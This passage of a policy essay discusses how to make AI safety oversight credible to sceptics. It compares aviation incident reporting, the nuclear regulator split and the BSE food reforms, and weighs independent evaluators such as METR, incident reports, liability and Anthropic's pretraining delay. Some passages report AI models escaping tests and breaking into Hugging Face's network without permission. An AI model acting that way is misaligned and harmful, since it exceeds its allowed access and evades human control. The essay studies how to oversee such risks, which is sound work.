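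Europe has enforceable rules for reasons beyond the fact that nobody powerful there called the danger a hoax. Most of the companies that the rules bind most tightly are American, so European politicians risk fewer jobs and less tax revenue by regulating them. The Commission also got its powers from a law that passed before the alarm of 2026, whereas Congress would have to pass a new one during it. A European leader who wanted to use the hoax accusation now would have to persuade a majority of member states and the Parliament to repeal an existing law, while an American president who dislikes a safety bill can refuse to sign it.

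## Institutions built for people who distrust them

Even after a federal safety law passes, people must test models, collect reports and give orders, and much of the public will suspect them too. Governments have faced this problem in aviation, nuclear power and food, and each time they moved a job from a distrusted body to one with less reason to abuse it.

### Pilots who would not report to the FAA

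In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but United did not share their warning outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then asked aviation workers to report their mistakes and promised not to punish them. Hardly anyone did, and according to Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS*, people saw reporting to the FAA as "confessing a crime to the police".

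The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA could not regulate or punish anybody and, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, wanted the data for its own research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report within 10 days, and NASA removes the names. The FAA may not seek anything that would identify the people involved, and NASA may not release it. If the FAA hears of the mistake some other way, it usually waives the penalty for the pilot who reported it, though not for crimes. Linda Connell, who directed the system for many years, told AOPA, the pilots' association, that the rules built trust by naming NASA, rather than an unspecified third party, as the recipient.

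Reports later rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The FAA had already promised leniency without success, so the change of recipient probably mattered a good deal. The FAA still pays for most of the system, so pilots evidently cared more about who could see their names than about who funded the office. But pilots also report to protect their licences, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Flying became much safer over the following decades, partly because of new instruments that warn pilots about the ground and other aircraft, and no one can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The reports also give only the reporter's side, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

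An AI version would let engineers report near misses to a body that can't punish them. The July break-in had a victim, Hugging Face, that could report it, but if a model escapes a test and does no damage, people outside the company that developed it may never hear about it. Disclosing an escape is now risky for companies. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both did so, and other companies will notice, whether or not the Commission is right to investigate. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots, while a description of an incident at one of five AI companies may identify the company and even the team.

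### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the 1960s critics increasingly complained that its rules on radiation and reactors were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission that October, and the NRC opened in January 1975. Another agency took over development and later became part of the Department of Energy. Wellock and Boyle (2025), official historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, describe how hard the split was to carry out.

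In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight", but it was judging its own credibility. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. Many of its staff had come from the old commission and brought their habits with them. The NRC became much stricter after the accident, and the nuclear industry has since complained that the rules make new reactors too expensive to build.

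The NRC's independence also depends on the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would face a similar danger. It would also sit in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. Both arrangements are open to the complaint that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission, which was that it promoted the industry it regulated.

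Britain's farm ministry had the same conflict over food. It was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and the safety of beef when vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Ministers spent years reassuring the public, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. An official inquiry later concluded that the government had not lied, because it had thought the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed.

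The Food Standards Agency took over food safety in April 2000. Ministers don't run it, its board meets in public, and it can publish its advice to ministers. Earlier controls on feed were already reducing the epidemic in cattle, which had peaked in the early 1990s, so the agency wasn't responsible for ending it. In the agency's own surveys in the 2020s, roughly seven in ten people who knew something about it said they trusted it, but there seems to be no comparable figure for the old ministry. The separation weakened once the scandal had faded. In 2010 the government moved some of the agency's work on the labelling and contents of food in England to the farm ministry's successor. After inspectors found horsemeat in beef products in 2013, the National Audit Office reported that the change had caused confusion about who was responsible.

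All three reforms were for people who thought the authorities would punish them or were too soft on an industry. None had to convince anybody that the danger existed, because pilots already knew that planes crash. A more independent AI regulator could satisfy someone who thinks companies write their own rules, but it would give someone who thinks AI risk is a hoax no new reason to believe the risk is real.

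### What people choose when they compare policies

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between policies whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could see how much each feature mattered. The policies prioritized safety or innovation, put the government or technology companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally.

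People chose safety-first policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They also preferred government control to company control, but by only about 3 points. If these effects add up, most people would choose a safety-first policy run by companies over an innovation-first policy run by the government. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government control, Brazilians leaned slightly towards company control, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

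Belief that AI is risky predicted whether people thought it needed regulation, but trust in government and trust in technology companies did not. This counts against both Hetherington's theory and the idea that distrust of companies by itself creates demand for rules. It suggests that the hoax accusation could do more harm by reducing people's sense of danger than by making them doubt the regulator. However, Hetherington expects trust to matter when people must sacrifice something, and agreeing that AI "requires regulation" involves no sacrifice.

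The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, not catastrophic risk. It offered only two kinds of authority, neither of which was an independent agency, an outside auditor or a court. No published conjoint experiment seems to have compared these options for the most powerful AI models. So although 86% of Americans support independent safety standards, it is unclear whom they would want to enforce them.

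### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the company began with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

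A month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Some METR staff had close friends at AI companies and worked in a building that also housed some of those companies' employees. Anthropic could also remove METR at any time. METR relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest, but it accepts free use of companies' models, which Gyges considers a valuable gift.

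People who believe Sacks's theory could also point to METR's funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in his "Doomer Industrial Complex", is now called Coefficient Giving. Gyges reports that it funded the organisation METR grew out of and a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there. These connections don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they would make it easy to accuse the auditors of being part of the plot.

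In November METR published its judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

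METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but Anthropic controlled what readers could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could state its main conclusions freely and reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But readers who trust neither organisation still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

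An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to hire auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for about half of the 473 factories they studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

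A government could similarly tax AI companies to pay for testing and choose each company's testers itself. This would address Karpf's fear of evaluators who depend on the companies they check. But judging whether an AI system might escape control is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and few organisations can do it yet. Anthropic has started to increase the supply of evaluators by hiring the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in the technology's reputation. It also began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, Karpf's example of a failed auditor, though it broke away before Enron collapsed.

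### Incident reports and whistleblowers

People need less trust to believe a published report of something that has happened than to believe a forecast. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. But the companies first decide whether something counts as an incident, and a yearly summary may contain too little detail to convince a suspicious reader.

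A company is more likely to report an incident if someone else might reveal it. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost $10 million in lost business. If a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, concealment is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $100 million. If whistleblowers raise that chance to 50%, the threshold falls to $20 million. New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $3 million, so the incentive to report has to come mainly from the threat of damage to a company's reputation.

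SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer who found a problem by accident might not qualify. Nuclear law goes further and requires disclosure. According to ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a director or responsible officer who learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must tell the NRC, and faces a civil penalty for knowingly failing to do so. A similar duty in AI would make it harder to dismiss an executive's disclosure as marketing, because the law would require the executive to make it.

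Whistleblowers who give only their opinion are easy to dismiss. Sacks dismissed Coxon, for example, by suggesting that the resignation was "orchestrated". Documents showing that a company had hidden a failed safety test would be harder to dismiss. Protecting whistleblowers also helps people who think the danger is exaggerated, since an employee could reveal that executives privately laugh at their own warnings.

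### Liability and narrow duties

Liability doesn't require anyone to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. If a company carelessly causes harm, its victims can sue. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax should expect few lawsuits and therefore little cost to the company. Liability might also appeal to conservatives who back specific measures but dislike new agencies.

Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI safety law. This partly answers the charge that Anthropic wants rules for its own protection, because a company seeking protection would ask to be exempt from liability if it obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

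One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most a fifth of what everyone else lost. After human extinction, nobody could sue. It can also be very hard to prove which model caused a harm or what reasonable care would have been. NRC's *Governing Legislation* describes how Congress guaranteed compensation for nuclear power accidents and limited what plant operators could owe. An AI company that asked for a similar limit would be asking the public to bear the rest of the risk, and critics of the industry would have good reason to suspect its motives.

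Lawmakers can also limit safety duties to the largest developers. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it harder to claim that the law exists to crush start-ups. Ordinary users don't have to fill in forms or give up a product. But smaller models can be dangerous too, as Newsom pointed out about SB 1047. A threshold based on computing power will also miss more models as developers learn to do the same work with less computing power. And a narrow law doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

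### Powers that expire

People who see AI safety as a pretext for control worry that the government will keep any power it gains and use it for something else. After COVID-19, legislators in many states responded to a similar worry by cutting health officials' powers. An AI law could include limits from the start. For example, an order to shut down a system might lapse after two weeks unless a court or legislature extended it, and officials might have to publish their reasons. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but still prefers them to leaving the decision to companies.

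Expiry dates on whole laws have a mixed record. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 but renewed most of them repeatedly, so the dates limited those powers less than they appeared to. It also gave the 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons a ten-year life and let it lapse in 2004, though polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. An expiry date makes a law easier to end, because opponents need only block a renewal vote rather than pass a repeal. If an AI law had an 80% chance of surviving each renewal, it would have only a 51% chance of surviving three.

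Short time limits make more sense for emergency orders than for duties to test models and report incidents. An official who shuts down a system for two weeks has used a great deal of power, whereas an incident report gives the government information but no control over what people can say or do with AI.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lottery, who hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject and make recommendations. It gives people who dislike rule by experts some say in how the experts' evidence is used. In a survey of 15 European countries, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that people with anti-elite views were more likely than others to support such assemblies. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended far more liberal abortion laws in 2017, and about 66% of voters agreed to remove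 the constitutional ban the next year.

Trials on AI have been smaller or had less influence. In 2023 an 11-member People's Panel on AI followed events around Britain's international AI safety summit and made recommendations. A panel of 60 people met in Belgium over three weekends in early 2024 to advise on the EU's approach to AI. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University to run an online forum on AI chatbots for about 1,500 people from four countries, but a sceptic could object that an AI company paid for it. None of these trials seems to have tested whether an assembly's support makes a safety law more acceptable to people who think the danger is a hoax.

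Organisers can influence an assembly's outcome by choosing the speakers, so the hoax theorists would need to choose some of the speakers themselves. A government can also ignore the result. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 French citizens on climate policy "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. Most voters may never hear of an assembly, just as many Canadians never noticed their carbon rebates. Ireland avoided this problem by giving everyone a vote on the result.

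### Anthropic's six-week delay

An AI company can also try to earn trust by restraining itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) from November to January. Anthropic would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend), and would extend it if progress was poor. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

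This pause could be a costly signal in Spence's sense. Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if a rival is three months behind, a six-week pause uses up about half of Anthropic's lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people could otherwise have been making products to sell.

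Investors, however, did not treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A cynical company that foresaw such a rise would have announced a delay too, so the public would learn nothing from the signal. But how informative the signal is depends on the loss the company expected, not on how its shares moved afterwards, and Amodei had some reason to expect a fall because technology shares fell after his essay in September. Investors may also have been responding to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

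Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A small safety benefit doesn't show that Anthropic is making a small sacrifice. But if the research hardly slows down, Anthropic probably gives up less of its lead than six weeks suggests.

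The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. A company has less reason to accept the full wait when its competitors don't have to, but accepting only a shorter one also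 makes its sacrifice less convincing.

Some people who fear AI were unimpressed. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed the figure to 85.

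Outsiders also can't see whether Anthropic is sacrificing anything by pausing pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. METR could settle the question by checking what Anthropic had planned and what its computers did in December, if Anthropic let it publish the answer.

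On balance, the six-week delay is modest evidence that Amodei believes his warnings. The staff moves are better evidence because they take people away from profitable work indefinitely. A much longer delay that METR confirmed would be more convincing.

### When people accuse the checkers too

The table shows how well each design answers the accusations people make about AI warnings. The entries are estimates, because nobody has tested these designs on people who hold each view.

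| Design | The danger is a hoax | Donors or insiders orchestrated the alarm | Safety is a pretext for control | The warnings are marketing or a distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Fair, if sceptics can rerun the tests | Poor, while testers and campaigners share donors | Poor, if the state picks the testers | Good, if companies don't pick or pay them |
| Incident reports | Good, because the events happened | Fair, if victims confirm them | Good, because reports restrict nobody | Good, because they cover present harm |
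| Whistleblower protection | Fair, if there are documents | Poor, because critics can call the source a plant | Good | Good, because it can expose private doubts |
| Liability | Good, because a safe product costs its maker little | Good, because a court hears both sides | Fair, because courts belong to the state too | Good, because victims can sue now |
| Duties on large developers only | Poor | Fair, because small rivals escape | Fair, because few people are affected | Fair |
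| Expiry dates and limits on orders | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Citizens' assembly | Fair | Fair, if sceptics choose some speakers | Fair | Fair, because members can raise present harms |
| Company self-restraint | Fair, if it is expensive | Poor | Fair, because no state is involved | Poor, when the shares go up |

A person who believes in a large enough plot can dismiss METR, the courts and the lottery as part of it, and would also suspect a second auditor added to check the first. Giving the accusers a role may help more. A law could let each party in Congress appoint half of an oversight board, so that people who call the danger a hoax would have their own representatives reading the evidence. Such a board could deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does, because no more than three of the commission's six members can belong to one party and it needs four votes to act.

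Liability and incident reports do best in the table because they require people to respond only to things that have already happened. For the same reason, they do the least to prevent a catastrophe that no smaller accidents precede. Safety tests and shutdown orders could prevent one, but they require people to trust somebody's judgement before there is any damage to see.

Legislators could narrow this gap with duties that begin only after a specified event. Voters who think AI is about to become dangerous and voters who think it never will could both accept such a law, because the second group would expect it never to take effect. But people may disagree about whether the event has happened, as METR and Anthropic did about the company's early warning threshold. Companies would also have a reason not to measure anything that might trigger the law. A test score would be a worse trigger than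 an event that outsiders can detect, such as an AI model breaking into another company's network without permission, as happened to Hugging Face.
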